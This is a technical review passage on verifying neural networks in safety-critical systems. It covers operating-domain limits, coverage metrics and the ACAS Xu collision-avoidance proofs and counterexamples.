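The latent numbers in these generators have no fixed physical meaning, so nobody can translate a range such as −0.8 to 0.8 into weather or light. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead train a generator whose latent inputs are physical quantities. A range of inputs then corresponds to a range of conditions, as it does in an ODD. They tested it on a car that must brake before reaching an obstacle, with 10,000 cells covering the car's distance and speed.

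Verification can be complete even when the image generator is a poor model of the simulator. Using an older greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. But that GAN scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's images, where 1 means identical. Their own colour generator scored 0.823 with about 29,000 parameters, while a colour GAN with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489. With their generator, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving 1,825 unresolved. For the colour result, they also had to use a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark.

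Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator's images to those from a real camera. They trained and tested the generator on simulated images, so a developer would need separate evidence that the generator represents the simulator and that the simulator represents the road. Estornell and colleagues warn more generally that learned generators may leave out images that the system will receive.

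### Does a human description fit the network at all?

Ryan and McDermid raise a more basic objection in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP 2024. They argue that people describe a domain by road layouts, weather and other things they understand, while a network's domain consists of numerical arrays. They call the two "fundamentally different" and expect safety engineers who rely on the human version to miss hazards and become overconfident. In one of their examples, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus, a mistake that engineers could not have predicted from limits on weather or road type.

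They also warn against assuming that conditions difficult for people are difficult for a network. Ghalan and colleagues' results support this warning. On the highway, the network trained only in clear conditions kept its lane in fog but left it in low sun, even though low sun seems like the milder condition.

Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design the system. They would then "interrogate" the trained network to find where it works, and use the gaps to design monitors and other protections. They propose further training only for gaps that are dangerous and that nothing else can handle. They admit that somebody would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms that safety engineers can use, and are unsure how feasible this is.

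One reply is that an image-formation model already does part of this translation. Paterson and colleagues, for example, calculate how much haze a classifier withstands, so their result is expressed in terms of haze. This limit comes from the network's behaviour and can differ from what a person would expect.

This reply answers the objection only for parameters that somebody has chosen to include. Haze and camera angle do not describe street art, so a proof over those parameters would not reveal the false bus. The missing air temperature in the take-off example is a similar problem, but no list could include everything that might appear on a wall.

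A second reply is that people need the human description whatever the network's domain looks like. A driver or dispatcher deciding whether to use the system today can check the visibility, but cannot check whether the coming images will lie in a particular region of pixel space. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a human description as sufficient, but a much weaker reason not to use one.

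Ryan and McDermid add that retraining can change the network's actual domain. Scene parameters help here because the developer can keep the same model and limits and rerun the verifier on the new network. The computing time varies widely. Ghalan and colleagues needed a few minutes for each network and condition, while Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor to complete the verification of the greyscale braking system once.

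## How can a developer show that the verified inputs cover the operating domain?

A developer has to show that the declared limits of the operating domain suit the intended use and, separately, that the verified inputs fill the space inside those limits. The first requires evidence about the world, which a verifier can't provide. For the second, if the network takes only a few measurements as input, the developer can divide the domain into cells and verify each one. A network that takes an image has far too many cells for this, and the percentage covered then depends heavily on what the developer counts.

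A claim can succeed on one point and fail on the other, as when the German sign reader was used in England or the heating controller had proofs for only part of its declared range.

### Are the limits right?

Developers can defend a limit by physics, regulation, sensor range or records of use. For the distance-keeping controller, the arguments might look like this.

| Ground | Limit it supports | Weak point |
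|---|---|---|
| Physics | The closing speed never exceeds the car's own speed | The car ahead might reverse |
| Regulation | The car's own speed stops at 36 m/s, about 130 km/h, because the law allows no more | Drivers can break the law unless the car stops them |
| Sensor range | The gap stops at 150 m because the radar measures no further | Something else must handle cars beyond 150 m |
| Exposure data | The gap starts at 5 m because recorded drives contain nothing shorter | An event missing from the records may still happen |

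Arguments from physics are usually the strongest, because a reviewer can redo the arithmetic and the result doesn't depend on how often a condition occurs. Exposure data are usually weaker because they can't rule out rare conditions. Suppose 10,000 hours of recorded driving contain no gap below 5 metres. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such gaps could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, could encounter as many as 30 of them a day.

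None of these grounds reveals an unidentified hazard or a parameter missing from the list, such as the air temperature behind the novelty data in the take-off example.

### Completeness and representativeness

In aviation, EASA asks applicants to check their training, validation and test data for completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD. They are representative if the applicant sampled them independently and in the right proportions. The two aims can conflict. A random sample of 10,000 airline take-offs would be representative, but it might include none from airports above 10,000 feet. Collecting 100 take-offs for every 1,000-foot band of altitude would cover those airports but distort the proportions.

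EASA suggests assessing completeness by dividing the input space into hypercubes (boxes in any number of dimensions) and counting the data points in each. The size of the boxes depends on the "granularity required" for each parameter, which the applicant has to justify. EASA also suggests projecting the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and looking for empty areas. Such a plot is a rough guide at best, because an empty area may correspond to an impossible combination of parameter values, and a plot can look full when the original space has gaps.

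EASA acknowledges that the assessment must proceed case by case and usually needs extensive expert judgement. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* therefore proposes a grid for choosing methods. For images, the Concept Paper says that checks on simple features such as brightness may be too shallow, because nobody can list every possible background.

Under the Concept Paper, the applicant should also verify that the trained model is stable over the whole ODD, including its edge and corner cases. But it describes formal methods in current research as apparently "limited to local evaluations". An applicant who follows it would therefore use proofs for some regions and test cases for the rest, and would need a way to combine the results.

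### Filling a small domain cell by cell

The designer of the toy alarm might require that no score exceed 1.5 for normal readings. Dividing each reading's range into four gives 16 cells. The verifier proves the requirement in 11 of them and finds a counterexample in each of the other five, so the proved cells add up to 69% of the declared domain. With eight divisions per reading, the verifier proves the requirement in 45 of 64 cells, or 70%. The network meets the requirement on 72% of the domain. Smaller cells bring the proved share closer to that figure but never above it, because a cell counts only if every point in it meets the requirement.

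Developers can use the same grid to organise tests. ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. The project studied a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, so that ground staff can plan maintenance. In April 2023, EASA reported that the project had used formal methods and supporting statistics to produce evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

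In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues consider this the closest existing approach to a completeness check, but too loose. The project demonstrated it only on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye, and did not specify how fine the subspaces should be. Stefani and colleagues also reject some geometric measures. A convex shape drawn around the data counts gaps in the data as covered, and adding up the volumes of spheres around the data points can give coverage above 100%.

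Their own method has five steps:

1. The developer merges parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no safety-relevant difference.
2. The developer sorts the dependencies between parameters into those that follow from physics and those that somebody must estimate from data.
3. These dependencies become constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations. Removing a combination merely because it is rare requires the certification authority's agreement.
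4. The developer divides each remaining parameter into bins, which should be narrower where a small change matters more for safety.
5. A program compares the resulting cells with the scenarios that the developer has already run. Each empty cell becomes a new scenario, and the process repeats until none are left.

Coverage is the fraction of the remaining cells that contain at least one tested data point. Stefani and colleagues require this fraction to equal 1. This is stricter than EASA's requirement, which they quote as "the necessary level of completeness".

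### A trial on VerticalCAS

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs. They divided relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32, and the time until closest approach into 60. The fifth input, the previous advisory, has nine possible values.

| Stage | Cells | Cells containing data |
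|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| Intruder's vertical rate and previous advisory reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Irrelevant encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows, about 300 for every occupied cell. Because many rows can fall in the same cell, the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage.

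Two constraints produced the final reduction. The first limits relative altitude according to the time left. The aircraft can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second. With 10 seconds left, a near mid-air collision is therefore impossible if the intruder is more than 633 feet above or below, because the aircraft cannot come within 100 vertical feet of it. With 26 seconds or more left, the whole range of ±1,500 feet matters.

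The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. About half of all the cells describe such encounters, so this constraint accounts for most of the reduction. It also casts doubt on Stefani and colleagues' statement that their method discards no safety-relevant combination. Suppose the aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and slowly descending, and the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Climbing 200 feet at that rate takes 8 seconds. A test in that cell could expose the dangerous advice, but the reduced grid omits it. The altitude limit doesn't have this problem, because it allows for the fastest possible manoeuvre whatever the network advises.

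Giving the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate a single bin each produced an even larger reduction, of 99.7%. Stefani and colleagues explain that the previous advisory keeps the advice consistent and does not describe the encounter's geometry, and that the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. But their ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, so even a score of 100% would cover only encounters with a level intruder. They present the study as a proof of concept, and its main practical result is the list of empty cells.

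A cell in this method counts as covered after a single test. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that somebody tried the region, not that the network behaves correctly there. Each cell spans 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second, so a single test leaves almost all of it unchecked. A verifier could check the whole cell. If each proof took a second, one processor would need about 21 hours for the 76,416 cells and 640 days for all 55 million, and many processors could share the work. Writing down which advisories are acceptable in each cell might be harder.

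The ratio also gives every cell equal weight. A developer who covered 99% of the reduced grid would still have 764 empty cells, and the most common encounter in service could be among them.

### Why cells don't work for images

Each additional input multiplies the number of cells. With ten divisions per input, four inputs give 10,000 cells, 78 inputs give $10^{78}$, and 784 inputs, the pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, give $10^{784}$. Jin and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated specifications using a grid with ten divisions per input. The grid worked well on a task with four inputs, but on tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs, the computation did not finish within six hours on a 64-core processor.

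Neighbourhoods of sample images avoid having to list every cell, but they fill almost none of the space. Let each pixel range from 0 to 1, and suppose a developer has proved that the answer stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Verification researchers call this set a ball of radius 0.1, although it is really a cube with sides of at most 0.2. Its share of the 784-dimensional space is at most

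$$0.2^{784}\approx10^{-548}.$$

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Balls around all of them would fill at most $60{,}000\times10^{-548}$, or about $10^{-543}$, of the volume.

Volume is arguably the wrong measure, because almost all of the space consists of pictures of static. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the inputs a network meets in operation as a "data manifold", usually a small subset of the input space. Volume also exaggerates small differences when there are so many dimensions. A box that left out one thousandth of each pixel's range would miss more than half of the space, although hardly anyone could tell its images from the ones it excluded.

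The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the balls cover the operating domain. If real images are what matter, the developer should count how many new ones fall inside the verified set. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) did this for the digits and found that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. The balls are too small to reach from one real image to the next, because even two images of the same digit always differ in some pixel by far more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

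A coverage percentage means little unless the developer states what it is a percentage of. The share of the domain's volume is a suitable measure when the inputs are a few physical measurements that can take any value in their ranges. For images, the share of new images that fall inside the verified set is more informative, if they come from the conditions of use. MNIST test images, for example, resemble the training images more closely than digits photographed on a wet parcel would. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the data manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, so a developer can estimate how much of it a proof covers but can't prove the figure.

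With an image-formation model, a developer can combine proof and sampling. The developer might prove the claim for every permitted fog density in one photograph, then repeat the proof for others. If the proof succeeds for all 300 photographs in a random sample from the conditions of use, the developer can be 95% confident that it would succeed for at least 99% of such photographs. This method covers the fog range completely but only gives a statistical estimate of how much of the scenery is covered.

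### Domains found from the network or from data

Some researchers search for regions where a proof succeeds, instead of declaring a domain first and trying to verify it.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one input and calculates the distance to the nearest input that violates the property. Every closer input is safe, so this distance is the radius of the largest possible verified ball around the starting input. One version then moves the centre until the ball touches the edge of the safe region on two sides. The other collects many balls, each starting near the surface of an earlier one.

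Chehade and colleagues tested this on a network with three inputs that predicts power flows in an electricity grid. The largest ball around a fixed point had a radius of 16.24, compared with 4.52 from a simpler bound based on how fast the output can change. Moving the centre gave radii three to nine times as large as those of the comparison methods. On the digit images, most balls had radii below 0.07, which is too small to connect one real image to another. They do not report what share of an operating domain the balls cover for either task.

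A faster solver is used for the larger networks, and its answer differed from the true optimum by up to 0.004 in the experiments. If such an error makes a ball slightly too large, the ball could contain a counterexample near its surface, so a safety claim would need an exact check.

AutoSpec, by Jin and colleagues, builds its decision tree from labelled data rather than from the network. Each path through the tree defines a box. The postcondition for a box is the most common label in the data inside it, or a range around the average value. A verifier can then check whether the network satisfies the postcondition throughout each box.

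| Task | Inputs | Source of specifications | Test points inside a box | Of those, points with the stated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network throughput | 4 | People | 41% | 90% |
| Network throughput | 4 | AutoSpec | Almost 100% | 72% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | AutoSpec | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Radio-beam selection | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 100% | 43% |

The high coverage is less impressive than it seems because the branches of a decision tree divide up the entire space. Nearly every new point falls into some box, including points unlike anything in the data. In the radio task, more than half of the test points contradicted their box's postcondition, so a network that satisfied all of those specifications would often be wrong.

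Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each box. With 50,000 records, a measured accuracy of 97% implies a true accuracy of at least 96.45%, at 95% confidence. But they calculate accuracy over the whole dataset, not just the records inside the box. If a box held 0.5% of the records and was wrong for all of them, the measured accuracy would still be 99.5%. This helps explain why every AutoSpec task passed the check on its guarantees, even the one with 43% in the last column.

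Geng and colleagues define a region by which hidden neurons are active and which are inactive for a given image. For the digit 1, they list the neurons that are active in at least 99% of the training images and those that are inactive in at least 99%. An image follows this pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state. They prove that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern as a 1, however far the image is from any training image. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%, compared with 0% for the balls.

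A higher percentage in the rule shortens the list of neurons, so the pattern covers more images but is harder to verify. At 100%, the list includes only neurons that behave the same way in all the training images. The pattern then covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but the verifier finds counterexamples. At 90%, the pattern covers only 11% of those test images. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), presents a method for finding patterns with as few neurons as possible, since each neuron removed from the list enlarges the region. It also applies the idea to VGG-19, a much larger image classifier.

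A pattern built from the network's own neurons can't show that the network is right. If the early layers respond to a badly written 7 as they would to a 1, the image can match the pattern for 1, and the proof guarantees the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches the pattern for 1, although they note that people might misread such images too. The 84% therefore measures the share of real images that the proof covers, and the evidence that the answers are correct must come from the labels.

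### When the domain fits the proof too well

Searching for regions where a proof succeeds can hide the failures that matter most. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images for which the competition had already produced counterexamples within a small radius. When they added the activation pattern to the precondition, the verifier proved all seven robust at a radius of 0.05. The network had not changed and still misclassified the counterexamples, but the new precondition excluded them from the domain.

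Narrowing the precondition can be legitimate if the system enforces the new one. A digit reader already computes its neurons' states each time it runs, so it can check them against the required pattern and send any image that doesn't match to a person. This check would reject about one in six genuine 1s. Without the check, the narrower precondition improves the claim but doesn't reduce the risk to users.

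The excluded inputs are also likely to be harder for the system than average, because a verifier tends to fail where the network's output is close to violating the property, which often happens in difficult conditions. Suppose the verifier proves the distance-keeping controller safe everywhere except at gaps below 10 metres with closing speeds above 15 m/s. Those cells may make up only 1% of the domain, but they include many of the situations that lead to crashes, and a developer who removes them can still report 100% coverage of the rest.

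Tracing a narrowed ODD back to the OD shows what the developer removed, and proofs need the same tracing. The developer should fix the limits of the domain before running the verifier and report coverage of both the original and narrowed domains. They should also explain why they excluded each region and identify the part of the system that handles it. If they derived the verified region from data, they should use new data to test whether it fits the conditions of use.

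As another safeguard, a developer can take the specification from a source other than the network under test. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives both preconditions and postconditions from older algorithms for the same task. It then measures how many observations the preconditions accept and how often the postconditions are correct for them. The network's weaknesses can't shape a domain that comes from a different algorithm. However, the domain will also leave out any cases the algorithm misses, and many new tasks have no older algorithm to draw on.

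A developer can still usefully compare regions found from the network with a domain already declared. Suppose the declared range of demand for one input of the power-flow network runs from 60 to 180, and the largest verified ball runs from 109 to 141. The grid operator then needs more verification, retraining or a fallback for demand between 60 and 109 and between 141 and 180. The same comparison matters for the ACAS Xu properties, some of which restrict the aircraft's speeds to a small part of their range.

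## Was ACAS Xu verified over its whole operating range?

No, the published proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover small parts of the input range, fix some of the inputs, or apply to a modified system. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) searched the full range for collisions and found several, even though it assumed perfect sensors and piloting. The networks are a compressed version of an early prototype, so this result doesn't apply to the standard ACAS Xu, which uses lookup tables.

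### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, tells one aircraft (the "ownship") when to turn to avoid another (the "intruder"). Its designers treated an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes and calculated a score for every advisory in every situation.

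According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the resulting table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after it was thinned by a factor of 180, it held five scores at each of 120 million grid points and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics can't store that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would fit, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The final set of 45 networks needs less than 3 megabytes.

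Seven quantities describe an encounter.

| Quantity | Range | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0–60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) | Network input |
| Bearing of the intruder from the ownship's nose | All directions | Network input |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | All directions | Network input |
| Ownship's speed | 100–1,200 ft/s (59–711 knots) | Network input |
| Intruder's speed | 0–1,200 ft/s | Network input |
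| Time until vertical separation is lost | Nine values, 0–100 s | Selects the network |
| Previous advisory | Five values | Selects the network |

Each network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

These inputs suit full coverage much better than pixels do, because almost every combination describes a possible encounter, and a grid with 20 divisions per input has only 3.2 million cells per network. A weakness of the ranges is that Bak and Tran took them from the networks' training data rather than from a description of the system's intended use, as Werner did for the pyCASX domain.

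The original table is finite, so a program could in principle check every entry. The system uses the nearest entry for inputs between grid points. A network instead computes a new score for every input, so testing it only at the grid points could miss errors between them.

### The ten properties and their input regions

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced ten properties of the networks, along with the verifier of the same name. The table converts the properties' angles to degrees and abbreviates "clear of conflict" to COC. The aircraft fly in the same direction at a relative heading of 0° and in opposite directions at 180° or −180°.

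| No. | Requirement | Distance (ft) | Bearing | Relative heading | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC scores at most 1,500 | 55,948 or more | All | All | 1,145 or more | 60 or less |
| 2 | COC is not the worst advisory | 55,948 or more | All | All | 1,145 or more | 60 or less |
| 3 | Not COC | 1,500–1,800 | Within 3.4° of ahead | 177.6° to 180° | 980 or more | 960 or more |
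| 4 | Not COC | 1,500–1,800 | Within 3.4° of ahead | 0° | 1,000 or more | 700–800 |
| 5 | Strong right | 250–400 | 11–23° left | −180° to −179.7° | 100–400 | 0–400 |
| 6 | COC | 12,000–62,000 | Over 40° left or right | −180° to −179.7° | All | All |
| 7 | No strong turn | All | All | All | All | All |
| 8 | COC or weak left | All | 135–180° right | −5.7° to 5.7° | 600 or more | 600 or more |
| 9 | Strong left | 2,000–7,000 | 8–23° right | −180° to −179.4° | 100–150 | 0–150 |
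| 10 | COC | 36,000–60,760 | 40–180° left | −180° to −179.4° | 900 or more | 600 or more |

Multiplying the fractions of the five ranges gives each region's share of a network's input range by volume.

| No. | Share of the input range | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 45 | Proved on 41, no verdict on 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
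| 3 | 1 in 40 million | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4 | Zero (one exact heading) | 42 | Proved on all |
| 5 | 1 in 180 million | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | All | 1 | No verdict |
| 8 | 1 in 900 | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | 1 in 32 million | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 | Proved |

Only property 7 covers the whole input range, and the verifier timed out on it. Property 8, which covers the next largest region, is false. Together, the successful proofs cover less than 0.1% of any one network's input range.

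Several regions are also much narrower than their descriptions suggest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe property 6 as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC". The formula includes every speed and most bearings, but only relative headings within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite, so it excludes a distant intruder crossing at right angles. The region also extends to distances of 62,000 feet, beyond the range of the training data.

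Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the requirement was wrong. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, showed a real difference between a network and the table. Simulations had also revealed this difference, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

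Papers can describe the same numbered property differently. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability of violating property 2, but says the property forbids "clear of conflict" from being the *best* advisory, whereas the 2017 formula forbids it only from being the *worst*. Comparing results for property 2 therefore requires checking the formulas as well as the number.

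The ten properties remain a standard test of verifiers. Ladner and colleagues used them in the 2026 competition, checking the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took more than four days in total.

### Why these properties do not rule out collisions

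All ten properties are open-loop and apply to a single decision, so a network could satisfy them and still advise left one second and right the next until the aircraft collided. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

Property 3, for example, covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, it takes them less than 0.7 seconds to come within 500 feet of each other, the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 14 feet in that time, so the network's advice, although it is what the property requires, comes far too late to prevent the near collision.

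Property 5 applies even later. It covers intruders 250 to 400 feet away and is tested on a network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation, so every input in its region is already a near mid-air collision. Requiring a turn away from the intruder is still reasonable at that point, but the proof is not evidence that the system prevents near mid-air collisions.

Avoiding collisions is a closed-loop property, so a proof must also include the aircraft's motion.

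### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove this closed-loop property over the full input range. They made several favourable assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- "Clear of conflict" means flying straight.
- The sensors make no errors.

They considered two vertical cases. In the first, the aircraft stay at the same altitude. In the second, the aircraft steadily approach the same altitude, so the time until they lose vertical separation falls by one second every second.

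These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, because real pilots react late and real intruders turn. They strengthen a counterexample, however, because the system must at least handle straight flight with accurate sensors, and a collision under those conditions is enough to show that it is unsafe.

Bak and Tran rounded the state of the encounter before passing it to a network, rather than analysing the networks layer by layer. They began with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Rounding in effect turns the network back into a large table, because every state in a cell produces the same advisory and one run of the network is enough to find it.

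The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. It takes a group of collision states and the advisory that immediately preceded them.
2. It calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. It rounds those earlier states and runs each network that could have been active. It keeps only the states in which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats the process from the remaining states. If none remain, that group of collisions cannot occur. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

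Working backwards keeps the starting set small. Four squares with 500-foot sides cover the collision zone, while the whole area within the system's range would need about 46,000. The search also has to cover 11 bands of own speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, five previous advisories and the two vertical cases. This gives

$$4\times11\times12\times240\times5\times2=1{,}267{,}200$$

partitions, each of which the program can check separately.

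A collision in the rounded system might be caused by the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay each one with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay has no collision, they halve one of the step sizes and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

Over the full range, it usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

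### Four collisions

Bak and Tran publish four encounters in detail. The last column below is calculated from their starting states and shows what the distance would have been if the ownship had ignored the system and flown straight on.

| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance at collision (ft) | Distance without any turn (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts beyond the system's range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | 493 |
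| B: intruder approaches from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | 4,260 |
| C: fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | 56,100 |
| D: slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 | 75 |

In encounter A, the intruder starts 62,001 feet away, just outside the system's range. The network outputs an advisory to turn weakly right as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that the system needs a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory.

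The starting state suggests that range is not the main problem. Without a turn, the aircraft would have passed 493 feet apart, barely close enough to count as a near collision. One second of the advised turn followed by straight flight would have increased the separation to about 575 feet. Instead, the networks kept the ownship turning until it was flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder and directly in its path.

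Encounter B is worse, because the system causes the collision. The ownship has already left the intruder's path when the network commands a right turn that brings it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of a collision-avoidance system compares the number of collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

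Encounter C also depends on the system's advice. The aircraft start 75 seconds away from losing vertical separation. If the ownship had flown straight, the two would have been more than 50,000 feet apart by the end of that time, but the advised turns keep it near the intruder until then. The final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit, but this still refutes the property.

In encounter D, the aircraft are on a collision course, and the system responds with a long weak left turn. About 16 seconds before the collision, the intruder is almost directly behind. Its bearing changes from −179.3 degrees to 179.4 degrees, a physical change of just over one degree, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the ownship turns back towards the intruder. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate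 for the root cause.

This fault comes from the way the inputs represent direction. The bearings −180° and 180° are the same physical direction but lie on opposite faces of the box that defines the input domain. A local robustness proof near one face would not compare the network's advice there with its advice at the opposite face. Using horizontal and vertical coordinates for the intruder's position would remove the jump in bearing, though the relative heading would still have one.

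Some of these speeds are arguably unrealistic. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at about 650 knots, well above an airliner's normal cruising speed. That may justify declaring a narrower range, but it doesn't justify excluding encounter D, where the intruder flies at 231 knots and the ownship at 66, both ordinary speeds for aircraft.

### A narrower range that passed

The first two collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the steps for position and speed. The search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and further refinement led to encounter C at 964.1 feet per second.

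The successful proof covers every direction and every intruder speed, but only 18% of the speed range for the aircraft running ACAS Xu. That part of the range starts at about 590 knots, which is faster than most aircraft fly, and certainly most drones.

The proof also depends on the rounding. A developer relying on the proof would have to install the same rounding step in the aircraft, because the original networks could give different advice between the rounded points. Bak and Tran think rounding could make certification easier but performance slightly worse.

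The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one that happens between checks. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time. The gaps between checks don't affect the four collisions, because in each one the aircraft are too close at the moment of a check.

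### What 1.5 million simulations find

The networks' developers originally evaluated them in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 10,000, but this result does not show whether the sensor noise or the networks caused the near collisions.

Bak and Tran ran the same number of simulations, 1.5 million, without noise, choosing the starting conditions uniformly from the whole range. They repeated this batch 100 times for each vertical case. The average number of collisions per batch was about 17 when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking.

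Simulation was therefore enough to show that the networks were unsafe, but it gave a misleading picture of where.

| | Lowest intruder speed in a collision (ft/s) | Highest own speed in a collision (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, same altitude | 927.6 | 452.3 |
| Backward search, same altitude | 390.1 | 881.6 |
| Simulation, shrinking vertical separation | Not reported | 343.0 |
| Backward search, shrinking vertical separation | Not reported | 964.1 |

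The backward search shows that the networks can cause a collision when the ownship is flying at nearly 1,000 feet per second. The 150 million same-altitude simulations produced no collision above 452 feet per second, so a minimum ownship speed of 500 feet per second would have seemed cautious to a developer using them to choose a safe operating range.

### Proofs with fixed speeds

Earlier researchers had obtained closed-loop proofs by fixing the speeds of both aircraft. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the ACAS Xu networks with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second, the intruder at 600, and both at the same altitude. They assumed the ownship first detects the intruder when it is 8,000 feet away. Unlike Bak and Tran, they checked every instant, including those between advisories.

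They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 cells and split the difficult ones further. After 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest remain undecided because their method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so it can't confirm a collision. The share proved was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. This pattern would help a developer decide where to retrain or add protection, but it applies to only one pair of speeds.

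Julian and Kochenderfer obtained a complete proof for HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source counterpart they built because parts of ACAS X were not public. Its range is 50,000 feet. It fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, so each of its 40 networks needs only three inputs: the intruder's two position coordinates and its relative heading.

They divided this input space into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier to find every advisory that each network could give in each cell. This took 227 hours of processor time. They then traced the encounters forward in time, assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell could occur anywhere in it, until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. This final set contained no collisions, so the aircraft stay safe for all later time, and the proof guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet.

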